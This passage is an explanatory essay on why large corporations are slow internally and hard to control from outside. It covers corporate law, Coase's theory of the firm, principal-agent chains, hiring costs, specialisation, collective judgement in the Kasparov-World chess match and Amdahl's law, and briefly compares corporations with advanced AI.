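# Why large corporations are slow inside and hard to control from outside, and how advanced AI compares

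## What is a large corporation, and who is supposed to control it?

A corporation is an organisation with a legal identity separate from the people who own it, run it or work for it. It can own buildings and patents, borrow money, sign contracts, sue, and be prosecuted. Nearly all large businesses are corporations, and so are many small ones. No legal threshold separates large corporations from small ones, but a large one usually has several levels of management and too many shareholders for them to run the business together.

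### The legal form

*Foundations of Corporate Law* (Armour, Hansmann and colleagues, 2017) finds that corporations share the same five legal features across countries: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management under a board, and ownership by investors. It draws mainly on seven countries, including the United States, Japan, Germany and Brazil.

Legal personality separates a company's assets from those of its shareholders. If a shareholder goes bankrupt, her creditors cannot seize the company's machines or force it to liquidate. The company's own creditors have first claim on those machines, so a supplier can deal with the company without asking who its shareholders are. The company can also outlive its shareholders. The *General Corporation Law* of Delaware, the state where many large US companies have their legal home, gives a corporation perpetual existence unless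 its founding document sets an end date.

Limited liability protects the owners' personal assets from the company's creditors. Owners can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts, which also caps what a penalty on the company can take from them. As Armour and colleagues explain, someone who might have to pay a company's debts out of her own savings would want a hand in running it, and she could do that for one or two companies at most. With her losses capped, she can own a little of many companies and watch none of them closely. The rule is younger than the corporation itself. It became a standard part of English company law only in the mid-nineteenth century, and shareholders of Californian corporations remained personally liable until 1931. The case for it is weaker when a company injures someone through carelessness. A bank can charge more for lending to a risky company,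 but the injured person never had the chance to set terms, and Armour and colleagues doubt that limited liability towards such people is necessary or even good for society.

Shareholders normally have votes and a right to profits in proportion to the capital they put in, but they do not manage the company. The Delaware Code places the business under the direction of a board of directors, whose members must be human. The holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove any director without giving a reason. The board appoints the senior managers or decides how they are chosen. The managers propose and carry out decisions, while the board approves the important ones and monitors the managers. The employees under them do most of the work, and the shareholders will probably never meet them.

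### Why firms exist at all

The law explains how people can set up a corporation, but not why they would want to work inside one. Ronald Coase took up that question as an economics student in the early 1930s. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), he recalled that his teacher in London believed prices coordinate the economy without anyone in charge: if builders need more bricks, the price of bricks rises and somebody makes more. Coase was puzzled that businesses still employed managers to coordinate work. Lenin had said that Russia's economy would run as one big factory, and many Western economists replied that this was impossible. Yet people in the West were already planning the work inside factories, some of them enormous.

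In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) pointed out that orders take the place of prices within a firm. A worker moves from one department to another because somebody orders him to, not because wages have risen there.

Coase's explanation was that using a market has costs. A buyer has to discover the going price, negotiate, draw up a contract, inspect the goods and settle any dispute. Economists now call the costs of these steps **transaction costs**, though Coase's 1937 article called them "marketing costs". An employment contract avoids many of them because one agreement replaces a long series. The employee accepts a wage and agrees to follow directions within certain limits. This is most useful when the buyer cannot say in advance what she will need. For example, an office that hires an assistant cannot list every letter and phone call it will need him to handle, and the employment contract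 means it does not have to negotiate a price for each one.

The argument seems to prove too much. If organising work inside a firm saves money, why does one giant firm not produce everything? Coase answered that the cost of organising rises as the firm grows. In symbols that he did not use himself, let *c(n)* be the cost of organising the *n*th transaction inside the firm, and *m* the cost of making the same transaction on the market. The firm gains by taking on more work as long as *c(n)* is smaller than *m*, and it stops growing where

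*c(n) = m*.

If another firm could organise the transaction for less than *m*, that lower cost is the limit instead. A furniture maker might employ its own carpenters and van drivers but buy its timber, because running a sawmill would cost it more in management and mistakes than dealing with a timber merchant does.

Coase gave three reasons why *c(n)* might rise:

- Each further transaction may cost more to organise than the one before.
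- The person in charge may make more mistakes about where people and materials would do most good.
- Staff and other inputs may cost more, because some people prefer the other advantages of a small firm and want extra pay to give them up.

He expected organising costs and mistakes to grow faster when a firm's activities are far apart, differ in kind, or face prices that change often. Technology can favour either larger or smaller firms. The telephone makes it easier to direct a distant branch, which favours larger firms, but it also makes it easier to get quotes from suppliers. If the second saving is greater, firms should shrink.

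Coase supported this theory of a firm's boundaries with reasoning and illustrations, but no measurements. More than fifty years later, he still agreed with the economist Oliver Williamson's criticism that the idea had seen little use because nobody had built transaction costs into a general theory. His way of framing the question has lasted. It treats a firm's size as a balance between two sets of costs, so anything that changes either set, such as a new machine or a new tax on sales between firms, should change the size of firms.

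### A chain of people relying on other people

Coase's article largely leaves aside the possibility that the person who receives an order may not carry it out. Economists speak of a **principal-agent problem** when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose aims differ and whose actions or knowledge it cannot fully observe. This problem usually goes together with **information asymmetry**, which means that one side of a relationship knows something relevant that the other does not. An employer would have little trouble with a lazy employee if she could see everything, and little need to monitor employees who wanted exactly what she wanted.

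Controlling a large corporation involves a series of such relationships. The public elects a legislature, the legislature passes laws and sets up a regulator, the regulator supervises the company, the board directs the managers, and the managers direct the staff.

**Example: the chicken counter**

Suppose a supermarket chain sells cooked chicken. Voters want food that will not make them ill, but few could say how cold a display cabinet has to be. The legislature cannot write a temperature rule for every product, so it passes a general food safety law and leaves the details to an agency. The agency has a few inspectors for several thousand shops. An inspector who visits once a year sees a clean counter and a neat logbook, but not how the shop stores its chicken the rest of the year.

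The company's board has approved a food safety policy and reads a summary of the results every quarter. A regional manager, whose bonus depends on keeping wages down, has cut one person from the Saturday shift. The remaining counter assistant is supposed to read the thermometer every four hours, but with a queue waiting, she writes "4°C" without looking.

Nobody in the example wants to poison a customer. The assistant wants to get through the queue, the manager wants the bonus, and the inspector has other shops to visit. At each step, people see less than the person they rely on. The only person who could have known the cabinet's temperature is at the opposite end of the chain from the voters who wanted it kept cold.

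The links differ in kind. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but a regulator normally cannot appoint or dismiss the board and has to work through rules, inspections and penalties. The board also answers to a second principal, the shareholders, who elect it and may care more about the wage bill than about the thermometer. Lawyers use the word "agent" more narrowly than economists do. Open Casebook's *The Basic Corporate Law Problem & Solutions* notes that managers are legally agents of the corporation, not of its shareholders.

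Corporate law allows directors to depend on what others tell them, because no director can personally check everything the company does. The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers and employees. A false entry in a logbook can therefore reach the board without any director having done anything wrong.

### Efficient, obedient to its owners, or obedient to the law

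People who call a corporation "out of control" may mean that it wastes money, that its managers ignore the shareholders, or that it breaks the law. These are separate problems, and fixing one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

Coase's theory is only about efficiency, meaning what a company gets for what it spends. It applies equally to a hospital and to the head office of a price-fixing cartel.

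Corporate law is mainly concerned with making companies obey their owners. Armour and colleagues trace most of it to three conflicts: between managers and shareholders, between controlling shareholders and other shareholders, and between shareholders and those who have contracts with the company, such as lenders and employees. Someone who lives downwind of the company's chimney but has no contract with the company falls outside all three, and has to rely mostly on other law for protection, such as pollution or negligence law.

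The interests of a corporation's owners can differ widely from the public's. *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) describes a 2010 Delaware ruling against the founders of Craigslist, the classified advertising website. The court found that they had failed in their duty to a shareholder, eBay, by protecting the company's culture at the expense of its share value. The ruling was based on harm to an investor, not to the site's users. Still, the duty to owners is looser than people often suppose. Kuipers, a computer scientist, concludes from the American cases that directors of a continuing business may consider employees, customers and the environment if they can justify doing so by the long-term value to shareholders.

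Regulators, prosecutors and courts try to make companies obey the law. A company that saves money by dumping waste in a river may run efficiently by its own accounts and serve its shareholders, as long as it isn't caught. Tighter board control over its managers would only make the dumping more reliable. In some places, corporate law does link obedience to shareholders with obedience to the law. The Delaware Code allows people to form a corporation for "any lawful business or purposes", and it lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages to it or its shareholders for careless decisions, but never for a knowing violation of the law.

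### Why people compare corporations with advanced AI

A large corporation can do things that no individual can, such as designing an airliner, and its aims may differ from the public's. Many people expect both to be true of advanced AI, meaning AI systems that could do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Corporations have existed for centuries, so they are an obvious place to look for precedents.

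Kuipers goes further and argues that a corporation is already an artificial intelligent agent. He uses "agent" as a standard AI textbook does, for anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, whether or not it acts on somebody's behalf. A corporation has goals and makes plans to reach them. It keeps some knowledge in databases and memos and most in the heads of its staff, and it draws conclusions through set business procedures. To show that a large company is distinct from even its most powerful member, Kuipers points to Apple, which pushed out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He grants that this independence is a matter of degree and disappears in a tiny company.

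Kuipers also insists that a corporation is not a person in the ordinary sense. It is probably not conscious, so it probably cannot feel the shame or guilt that restrains people even when they stay just within the law. It has no natural lifespan, and it can split, merge or set up a dummy company to hide who is responsible. Writing in 2012, he considered the danger of intelligent robots taking over very small and corporations the more pressing concern.

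People who accept the comparison between corporations and AI draw different conclusions from it. Some, like Kuipers, conclude that corporations are the real danger because they are powerful artificial agents that already exist. Others think AI will be no worse than corporations, which societies have lived with for a long time. A third group thinks people can learn about controlling AI from how owners, courts and governments control corporations.

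## Why can't a corporation simply hire its way to more capacity?

A company can hire more people when it has more work than its staff can do. This is harder than Coase's employment contract makes it sound, because a new employee costs the company a good deal before she does a full day's work. Her **hiring cost** is everything the company spends to make her fully productive, including the search for her, her training, her colleagues' time and her low output at first.

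### What one new employee costs

Some of the most detailed figures on hiring costs come from apprenticeship surveys of Swiss and German firms. *Hiring costs and labor market tightness* (Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser, 2018) puts the average cost of filling a skilled job in Switzerland at about 16 weeks of wages. Nearly four-fifths of this cost comes after the company has found the person it wants: 53% from the newcomer's low initial output and formal training, and 26% from the time that colleagues lose while showing her the job. The search accounts for the other 21%.

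Aepli, Muehlemann and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Hiring Costs for Skilled Workers on Apprenticeship Training*, use the same three parts and write the total as

*C = s + a + r*,

where *s* is the cost of the search, *a* the cost of the newcomer's adaptation and *r* the cost of disruption to colleagues. For *s*, firms report what they spent on advertisements and agencies and how many hours their own staff spent on recruitment. For *r*, they report how many hours colleagues spent instructing the newcomer. The researchers then multiply the hours by wages.

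Adaptation is harder to measure because slow work produces no invoice. Swiss firms estimate how many days a newcomer is less productive than an average skilled worker, and by how much. German firms estimate her productivity on arrival and how long she needs to catch up, and the researchers assume steady progress in between. Suppose she starts at 60% of a colleague's output and gains ten percentage points a month. On the researchers' method, she is a quarter less productive on average over four months, so the firm pays four months' wages for three months' work. It also pays for course fees and her wages on training days. All of this rests on estimates by whoever answers the questionnaire, usually the person in charge of training or personnel, not on records of output.

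The estimated cost of a hire depends heavily on what researchers count. *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany* (Muehlemann and Pfeifer, 2013) used a survey of 1,001 German firms and put the cost at just over eight weeks of wages, or about €4,700 per hire. That included the search, low initial output and training courses, but not colleagues' time. Aepli et al. used later German surveys that did ask about colleagues' time, and calculated a cost of about a third of a year's salary, around half of it due to disruption. Without that half, the later figure would be between eight and nine weeks of salary.

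The cost in euros has since risen. Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training, BIBB (2025), reports an average of about €13,700 per skilled vacancy in 2022/23.

### Why hiring in bulk brings no discount

Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker (2012), in *The costs of hiring skilled workers*, found that the more workers a Swiss firm hired, the more each additional hire cost. The average cost of a hire ranged from 10 to 17 weeks of wages, depending on the size of the firm, but the cost of one more hire reached 24 weeks. They found no sign of a fixed cost that a firm could spread over many newcomers, as it might spread the cost of one advertisement or training course.

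Muehlemann and Pfeifer found a similar pattern in Germany. Their formula for total hiring costs has the form

*C = k × H^α*,

where *H* is the number of hires and *k* stands for wages, firm size and other influences. If *α* were 1, every hire would cost the same. They estimated it at 1.33, which means that a firm making 1% more hires pays about 1.3% more in total. Doubling the number of hires multiplies the total by about 2.5 and makes each hire about a quarter more expensive.

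The reason for this is less certain. When Muehlemann and Pfeifer separated recruitment costs from adaptation costs, they found that recruitment clearly became more expensive as firms hired more people. The estimate for adaptation was of similar size but too imprecise to rule out no effect. A shortage of candidates is plausibly part of the reason, because a firm that needs many people soon runs out of those who are easy to find. Blatter and colleagues report that average hiring costs fell by more than 5% for each additional percentage point of unemployment. However, Muehlemann and Pfeifer mention French studies in which further hires cost the same as earlier ones, or less.

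**Example: doubling a department**

Suppose a department has 1,000 employees and hires 200 people a year. If each hire costs 16 weeks of wages, the total is 3,200 weeks of wages a year. That is roughly 6% of the department's annual payroll, which a healthy company can afford.

Head office now wants the department to grow from 1,000 people to 2,000 within a year. If 10% of the original staff leave in the meantime, the department has to hire 1,100 people, including 100 to replace those who left. If each hire costs 16 weeks of wages, the total is 338 person-years of wages. At 24 weeks each, it is 508 person-years, about half of what the original staff earn in a year.

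Even 508 years may be too low. Blatter and colleagues' 24 weeks was the cost of the most expensive hires in ordinary Swiss firms, and it is unusual for a firm to double in a year. If the German formula held for such a large jump, going from 200 hires to 1,100 would raise the cost of each from 16 weeks to about 28. The formula may well not hold, since it comes from firms that had 24 skilled workers on average.

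Little of this money would go out as a separate payment. At 16 weeks per hire and with the Swiss proportions, the original staff would spend about 88 working years instructing newcomers. That is close to 9% of their work for the year, in the same year that head office wants more from them. The company cannot copy an experienced employee the way it might copy an AI system.

### Do hiring difficulties keep firms small?

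Hiring can be expensive without holding firms back. A thriving firm may have more trouble finding staff simply because it wants more of them, so comparing firms that struggle to hire with firms that don't reveals little about whether hiring difficulties limit growth. In *Hiring Difficulties and Firm Growth*, Le Barbanchon, Ronchi and Sauvagnat (2025) therefore looked for difficulties unrelated to a firm's own success.

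They used vacancies that French firms had posted with the public employment service between 2010 and 2017. For each occupation, local area and year, they calculated an index of difficulty between 0 and 1, which rises when more vacancies stay unfilled or when filling them takes longer. In a typical occupation, employers never filled about 16% of vacancies and took about 40 days to fill the others. The researchers then worked out how exposed each firm was:

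*D = Σ sₖ × hₖ*.

Here *sₖ* is the share of the firm's staff who worked in occupation *k* in 2009, and *hₖ* is the difficulty of hiring for that occupation, measured using only vacancies in other industries.

Suppose one car manufacturer employs many IT engineers and another in the same town employs mostly mechanical engineers. If local banks start hiring IT engineers, the first manufacturer will find it harder to recruit, whatever is happening to its car sales. The researchers compared firms within the same industry, area and year, so a local slump in the car trade could not explain the difference between the two manufacturers.

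When hiring difficulty rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between firms), employment fell by about 9%, sales by 6% and profits by 10%. The employment result held after excluding managers, and after excluding firms that employed more than 1% of the local workers in an occupation.

Hiring difficulties make firms noticeably smaller than they would otherwise be, but they are far from the main reason why firms differ so much in size. Their effect is 9% of one standard deviation of employment, which comes to less than 1% of the variance, the usual statistical measure of how much a factor explains. The paper's abstract describes this as "around 9% of the variation in firm size", which is easy to misread. The average firm in the data had 14 employees, so the evidence about giant corporations is indirect, though the effect tended to be stronger among the larger firms and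 for specialised and highly skilled jobs.

Firms coped by paying their existing staff more, keeping them longer, and asking applicants for over six months less experience. The working paper *Beggars cannot be choosers* also finds that firms lower their hiring standards when workers are scarce, but it finds no evidence that they raise starting wages.

Better pay might not have solved the problem. Bertheau, Larsen and Zhao surveyed more than 2,000 Danish firms for *What Makes Hiring Difficult?* (2023), and around 70% agreed that a lack of qualified workers discouraged them from hiring. Firms that paid well were as likely to agree as firms that paid less.

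### Fast growth costs more than large size

The cost of each extra hire seems to rise with the number of hires relative to existing staff, rather than with the number of hires alone. A corporation with 100,000 employees therefore probably doesn't face crippling hiring costs, even though it has to make thousands of hires a year just to stay the same size.

Bloesch, Larsen and Yding (2024), in *Monopsony with Recruiting*, followed 1,594 Danish exporters through sudden changes in foreign demand for their products. Firms whose demand rose hired more staff and stayed larger for years. People who moved to these firms in the year of the increase got bigger pay rises than usual, but those who joined two years later, when the firms were larger and no longer growing, did not.

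In the economists' model, existing employees help with recruitment, for instance by telling their friends about a job. The cost of each vacancy is

*c × (V / N^(1−σ))^χ*,

where *V* is the number of vacancies, *N* the number of existing employees and *c* a constant. The value of *χ* determines how steeply the cost climbs when a firm recruits harder, and *σ* determines whether size is a handicap in itself. If *σ* is zero, only the ratio of vacancies to employees counts, so a firm with ten times the staff can fill ten times the vacancies at the same cost for each. With *χ* at 2, the value that Bloesch and colleagues chose to fit other evidence on hiring costs, a firm that doubles its vacancies without having more staff pays four times as much for each one.

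The Danish wages are consistent with a *σ* of zero, but the estimate is imprecise enough that a firm that has grown by 10% might pay newcomers about 3% more. A separate comparison across the Danish private sector supports the economists' reading. Among firms with at least 20 employees, a firm twice the size of another pays less than 1% more, after adjusting for differences between their workers.

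This fits the Swiss and German findings better than it first appears. Muehlemann and Pfeifer also found that hiring costs rose when firms hired more people relative to their existing staff, and that larger firms could make a given number of hires more cheaply. Hiring costs therefore limit how fast a corporation can grow much more than how large it can eventually become. Coase instead attributed the limits of a firm to the cost of organising the work once people are hired.

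### Replacing someone who leaves

Even a department that isn't growing has to replace people who leave, and their replacements are rarely as useful at first. Muehlemann and Pfeifer report that skilled new hires in Germany take an average of 3.75 months to become fully productive. In the Danish survey, a quarter of firms expected a new employee to need at least a year to match an average colleague in a similar job.

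It is hard to measure how much a departure harms a firm, because people often leave for reasons connected with the firm. For example, the best staff may be the first to leave a company that is already failing. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) avoids this problem by studying 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany. If a firm could immediately hire an identical replacement at the going wage, a death should not affect what it pays everyone else. Instead, the remaining workers' wages rose on average, and they became more likely to stay. The wage rises were concentrated among people in the same occupation as the person who had died, presumably because they could take over the work and the firm could not easily find others like them outside.

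Jäger and colleagues conclude that replacing a worker is expensive, but they had no direct record of the cost. They estimated it with a model, using changes in coworkers' wages and employment.

Losing a specialist can hurt colleagues instead of improving their bargaining position. In an earlier version of the study, Jäger and Heining found that when a highly skilled or specialised worker died, the wages of colleagues in other occupations fell. If a laboratory loses its only chemist, the three technicians who prepare the chemist's samples do less valuable work until the laboratory finds a replacement, and hiring a fourth technician would not help.

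### Adding people to a late project

All these burdens come before the benefits, which is awkward when there is a deadline. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Programmers call this Brooks's law. His reasons were that the existing team has to stop and teach the newcomers, someone has to divide up the work again, and a larger team spends more time communicating.

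The time newcomers take from experienced colleagues can be enough by itself to cancel the gain from hiring. Suppose a team of ten is late, and the manager adds five people. For six weeks, each newcomer does half the normal amount of work and takes up 60% of an experienced colleague's time. Each week, the newcomers add 2.5 person-weeks of work but take up 3 person-weeks of their colleagues' time, so the team of fifteen gets less done than the original ten did.

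If the ten had five weeks of work left, the project finishes a day or two later than it would have without the newcomers. If they had ten weeks left, it finishes about a week earlier, because the newcomers have time to learn the job and make up for the delay. With these numbers, the extra people help only if at least six and a half weeks of work remain.

Brooks admitted that he was oversimplifying. His law hardly applies to stuffing envelopes, which a newcomer can learn in a minute and do without talking to anyone. It applies best to work that takes months to learn. For that kind of work, a company has to hire before it is short of people, and it risks paying them to sit idle if the customer orders it expected never come.

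## Why don't thousands of experts add up to one much greater expert?

A company that enlarges a department can do far more work, and its staff together know more than any one of them. But even if everyone in the department knows the job, the company may be no better than its best employee at choosing a strategy or spotting the flaw in a design. How much else it gains from its size depends on whether people can divide the work and whether anyone can tell which of their answers is best.

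### Experts know more about less

Each person needs years to acquire knowledge, whereas a company can use a machine the day after buying it. The economist Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* that learning takes more effort as knowledge accumulates, because every generation starts from nothing and must learn more before it can add something new.

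People can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower field. Jones writes the cost of an education as

*E = (b × D)^ε*,

where *b* is the breadth of a person's expertise, *D* is the depth of knowledge in the field, and *ε* determines how steeply the cost rises with the amount learnt. If the depth of a field doubles, someone who puts the same effort into her education can cover only half as much of it. Where four people could once cover the whole field between them, it now takes eight.

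Jones looked for signs of this in 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. He found that:

- the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, an increase of 35%, and it rose in all 36 of the technical categories he examined
- the average age at which inventors first appeared on a patent rose by 0.66 years per decade
- inventors who worked alone became less likely to change fields between one patent and the next, by about 6% per decade.

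The age figure is the least reliable. Patents do not list dates of birth, so Jones searched a website of public records for each inventor's name and postcode. He found a unique match for about a quarter of the inventors, and those he matched were not a random sample. He also counted only people whose first patent came between the ages of 25 and 35. All the data are now more than 25 years old.

Jones estimated how much knowledge lay behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and their inventors, when they worked alone, were less likely to change fields. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Teams might have grown for reasons unrelated to the burden of knowledge, such as cheaper phone calls, but that would not easily explain these differences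 between fields.

The average age at first invention, however, was about 29 in nearly every field. People in difficult fields seem to learn a smaller part of their subject instead of studying for much longer than others. Jones suggests that this is because people can choose their field, and few would accept a much longer education for the same expected income.

The invention of the microprocessor shows how narrow expertise can become. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their plan into a working chip. According to an account that Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who knew how.

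Specialisation has a drawback for the economy as a whole. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010), a later study of notable inventions, found that innovators are productive for a shrinking part of their lives. If each researcher also covers less ground, a country needs more of them to keep up the same rate of progress. Jones offers this as one explanation for why productivity growth did not speed up during the twentieth century, even though far more people went into research.

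### What a team of specialists can't do

A team with experts in engines, aerodynamics and electronics can design an aircraft that none of them could design alone, because the team covers more subjects than any one person can. But when a problem lies entirely within the engine, the team is usually no better than its engine expert.

Work is easiest to divide when people need to know little about each other's parts. The electronics expert needs to know how much power the engine will supply, but not how its designer shaped the turbine blades. Some problems can't be divided this way, because the answer depends on one person seeing several facts together.

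**Example: three specialists and one patient**

A patient with a rash, failing kidneys and a numb foot sees a different specialist for each symptom. Each specialist has an ordinary explanation: an allergy for the rash, high blood pressure for the kidneys and a trapped nerve for the foot. Together, the symptoms suggest inflamed blood vessels, which can damage the skin, kidneys and nerves.

Between them, the hospital's staff know everything needed for the diagnosis, but nobody has put it together. A meeting would help if each specialist mentioned the right detail and somebody present saw the connection. Adding a foot specialist would bring more knowledge but might make no difference. A general physician might recognise the disease despite knowing less about skin than the first specialist and less about kidneys than the second.

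### Keeping the best of many ideas

A company can give the same whole problem to many people, rather than dividing it among them, and use the best answer. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, uses a simple model to show how much this could achieve.

In the model, each person proposes one idea. The quality of an idea is a random number from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. The company always picks the best one. With *n* people, the expected quality of that idea is

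*Q = 100 + 20 × m(n)*,

where *m(n)* is the average value of the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two people and 2.51 for a hundred.

Miles gives results of about 107 for two people and 135 for a thousand, which are too low for a standard deviation of 20. Recalculating them with the formula gives:

| People proposing an idea | Expected quality of the best idea |
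|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 10,000 | 177 |

A thousand people do very well by this method. One person working alone would match their average result about once in 1,700 attempts. But the gains shrink quickly. Going from one person to ten raises the expected score by 31 points, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by only 12. Even if all eight billion people on Earth proposed an idea, and the bell curve still held at such extremes, the best idea would score about 228 and would still be one that a single person had thought of.

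The scores have no natural unit, so an idea that scores 150 is not necessarily worth 1.5 times as much as one that scores 100. In some businesses, a slightly better idea wins the whole market. So the model is more useful for comparing ways of organising people than for valuing what they produce.

The model is clearly too favourable in assuming that every idea is independent of the others. Colleagues who took the same courses and read the same market report will often think of the same things and make the same mistakes. If the quality of their ideas has a correlation of 0.5, half of the variation is common to all the ideas, so the company cannot avoid it by choosing among them. The standard deviation among the ideas then falls from 20 to about 14, and the expected quality of the best of 100 ideas falls from 150 to about 135.

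### Someone has to recognise the best idea

Miles's model also assumes that the company always knows which idea is best. In practice, somebody has to judge, and the judge can be wrong. Let *ρ* be the correlation between different people's ideas, and *r* the correlation between the judge's scores and the part of quality that varies between the ideas. The expected quality of the idea she picks is then

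*Q = 100 + 20 × √(1 − ρ) × r × m(n)*.

When both correlations are 0.5, a hundred people and their judge reach a score of about 118. One talented person whose typical idea scores 120 would do slightly better alone.

If the company expanded from 100 people to 1,000 and kept the same judge, the result would rise to about 123. Keeping the original 100 and finding a judge with a correlation of 0.7 would raise it to about 125. These correlations are illustrative, not measured, but they show why a company might gain more from one better decision-maker than from 900 more people making suggestions.

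The judge matters less when the company can easily test an idea. An online shop can show two versions of a page to different customers and count the sales, so nobody has to know in advance which version is better. A rocket company can launch a rocket to find out whether it explodes, but that is expensive, and finding the fault in the drawings instead takes nearly the same skills as designing a rocket that works. A company considering a merger can't try it out first.

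When an idea is hard to test, a company will not knowingly adopt it unless its decision-makers recognise that it is good, even if several employees have thought of it. In 2016 the computer program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a commentator at first took for a mistake. It turned out to be one of the most important moves of the game. A committee of strong human players would probably have rejected it.

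Hiring people from different fields makes a company's ideas less alike, which makes having many ideas more valuable. But it also makes the ideas harder to judge, because the person in charge has to compare proposals that rest on subjects she has never studied. She can ask an expert in each field for advice, but if the experts disagree, she still has to choose between them without understanding their subjects.

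### Kasparov against the World

A chess game in 1999 tested the combined judgement of thousands of people. Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, played White over the internet against anyone who wanted to take part. His opponents, known as the World Team, voted on each of Black's moves.

*The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) describes how the team that played Kasparov worked. Four young players, aged 14 to 19, each recommended a move. An estimated 5,000 people voted, and at least nine in ten of them saw only these recommendations. The rest discussed the game on an online bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became the regular, respected analysts. Marko was a volunteer who picked out the most useful contributions for the others.

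Kasparov won, but it took him 62 moves over four months, and the World Team played far better than Microsoft, the game's host, had feared. The team's tenth move was new to chess and surprised him. After 50 moves, the position was still a draw with correct play.

Much of the credit belongs to Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion and one of the four advisers. She collected the bulletin board's analysis, added her own, and gave voters detailed reasons for her recommendations. They followed her on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

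Krush, Regan and Hodges point out in *The Kasparov-World Queen Endgame* that the team had to find the best move and also persuade enough people to vote for it. A good idea could fail for lack of support before anyone had examined it properly. In *Kasparov Versus the World*, her account of the middle of the game, Krush describes a risky capture that the team, playing Black, could have made on move 33. She may have been the only official adviser who looked at it, and she doubts that it could have won the vote whatever the analysis showed. Three moves later, the move that kept Black in the game won the vote by less than one percentage point.

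On move 51, the voters rejected the analysts' choice for the first time since the opening. Some people claimed to have rigged the result by voting repeatedly. Microsoft replied that this was impossible, but a member of the team soon disproved this by casting about 5% of all the votes himself for a move that gave away Black's queen.

Black could still have drawn until move 54, when the World Team made the decisive mistake of advancing a pawn that Kasparov could take. Marko and Haworth note that Black needed to move the queen to the centre instead. One of the four advisers had recommended that move, and two others had suggested a different queen move, which computers later showed would also have drawn. The voters trusted Krush, who had recommended the pawn move.

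Three of the four advisers had therefore proposed a move that would have saved the game. The voters had a sensible reason to ignore them, because Krush had by far the best record. Few voters could have checked the analysis themselves, and even the strongest analysts got this position wrong.

It was only one game, and not quite a contest between one mind and thousands. Kasparov sometimes consulted two other players, used a computer, and read the World Team's bulletin board. The World Team had computers and the help of several grandmasters. Its voting system was also a poor way to make decisions. Marko and Haworth mostly blame bad planning and communication, because the advisers worked too independently and nobody had set up a link between the bulletin board and the voters. On move 58, Krush's recommendation reached Microsoft late because of an email problem, although Black's position was already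 lost.

A company would have solved the problem of repeated voting by putting somebody in charge, but this would also have limited the team to moves that person could recognise as good. A company that had to play chess as well as Kasparov would do best to hire him.

### Doing more work without answering sooner

The match timetable gave Kasparov 12 hours for each move and the World Team 36. The team's advisers had 12 hours to study the position and write recommendations, discussion and voting took 18, and checking the votes took 6. More voters would not have shortened any of these steps.

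Engineers distinguish between **throughput**, how much work a system finishes in a given time, and **latency**, how long one piece of work takes from start to finish. A bank might decide 1,000 mortgage applications a day and still take two weeks over each one. If applications are waiting for a surveyor, hiring more surveyors will shorten the wait, but a surveyor will still need time to visit each house, and the bank's lawyer will still have to wait for the survey before reading it.

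Adding people can shorten the time a job takes when they can work on different parts of it at once. Ten people can add up a list of 1,000 numbers by taking 100 each and combining their totals. Other jobs consist of steps that depend on each other, so a second person has nothing to do until the first has finished. Most jobs include some work that can be split up and some that has to be done in order.

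Gene Amdahl, a computer scientist, explained in 1967 how such a mixture limits a computer with several processors. The same reasoning applies to people. If *s* is the share of a job that has to happen in sequence and *N* is the number of workers, then

*speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)*.

Amdahl's law describes how the part of a job that must be done in sequence limits the speedup from adding workers. If a job would take one person 100 days and 20% of it must be done in sequence, four people need 40 days: 20 for the sequential part and 20 for the rest, which they share. Ten people need 28 days, and a hundred need almost 21. No number of workers can finish in less than 20 days, so the job never gets more than five times faster. Even this is optimistic, because the formula leaves out the time people spend teaching and talking to each other. For this reason, Brooks expected adding people to make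 some late projects later.

John Gustafson, another computer scientist, objected in 1988 that people with more capacity usually take on larger jobs. Suppose the sequential part still takes 20 days, but ten people then work in parallel for the remaining 80 of the 100 days. They can do 20 + 80 × 10 = 820 days' worth of work, over eight times as much as one person. Large companies regularly benefit from this because they can choose projects that keep thousands of people busy. But a customer who only wants the original 100-day job still has to wait at least 20 days for it.

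Some steps have to happen in sequence however a company organises its staff. A drug company can hire more doctors to find patients for a trial, but if the patients have to take the drug for a year before anyone can see whether it works, hiring more doctors won't shorten that year.

Other steps take as long as one person needs to think them through. If a company's chief lawyer needs a day to read a 90-page contract, the company needs at least a day to approve it, and longer if it first has to pass through several levels of management. If the company instead gave one page to each of 90 lawyers, they would finish in minutes, but none of them would notice that a definition on page 3 changes the meaning of a penalty on page 88.

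## How does information get lost between the front line and the top?

The 90 lawyers could still catch the mistake by comparing notes, but any two pages might conflict, so all 4,005 pairs of lawyers would have to talk. At ten minutes per pair, each lawyer would spend almost 15 hours in conversation, far longer than the working day their boss needs to read the contract alone.

In general, a group of *n* people contains

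*n × (n − 1) / 2*

pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950 and 1,000 form 499,500, so a group that grows tenfold has roughly a hundred times as many possible conversations.

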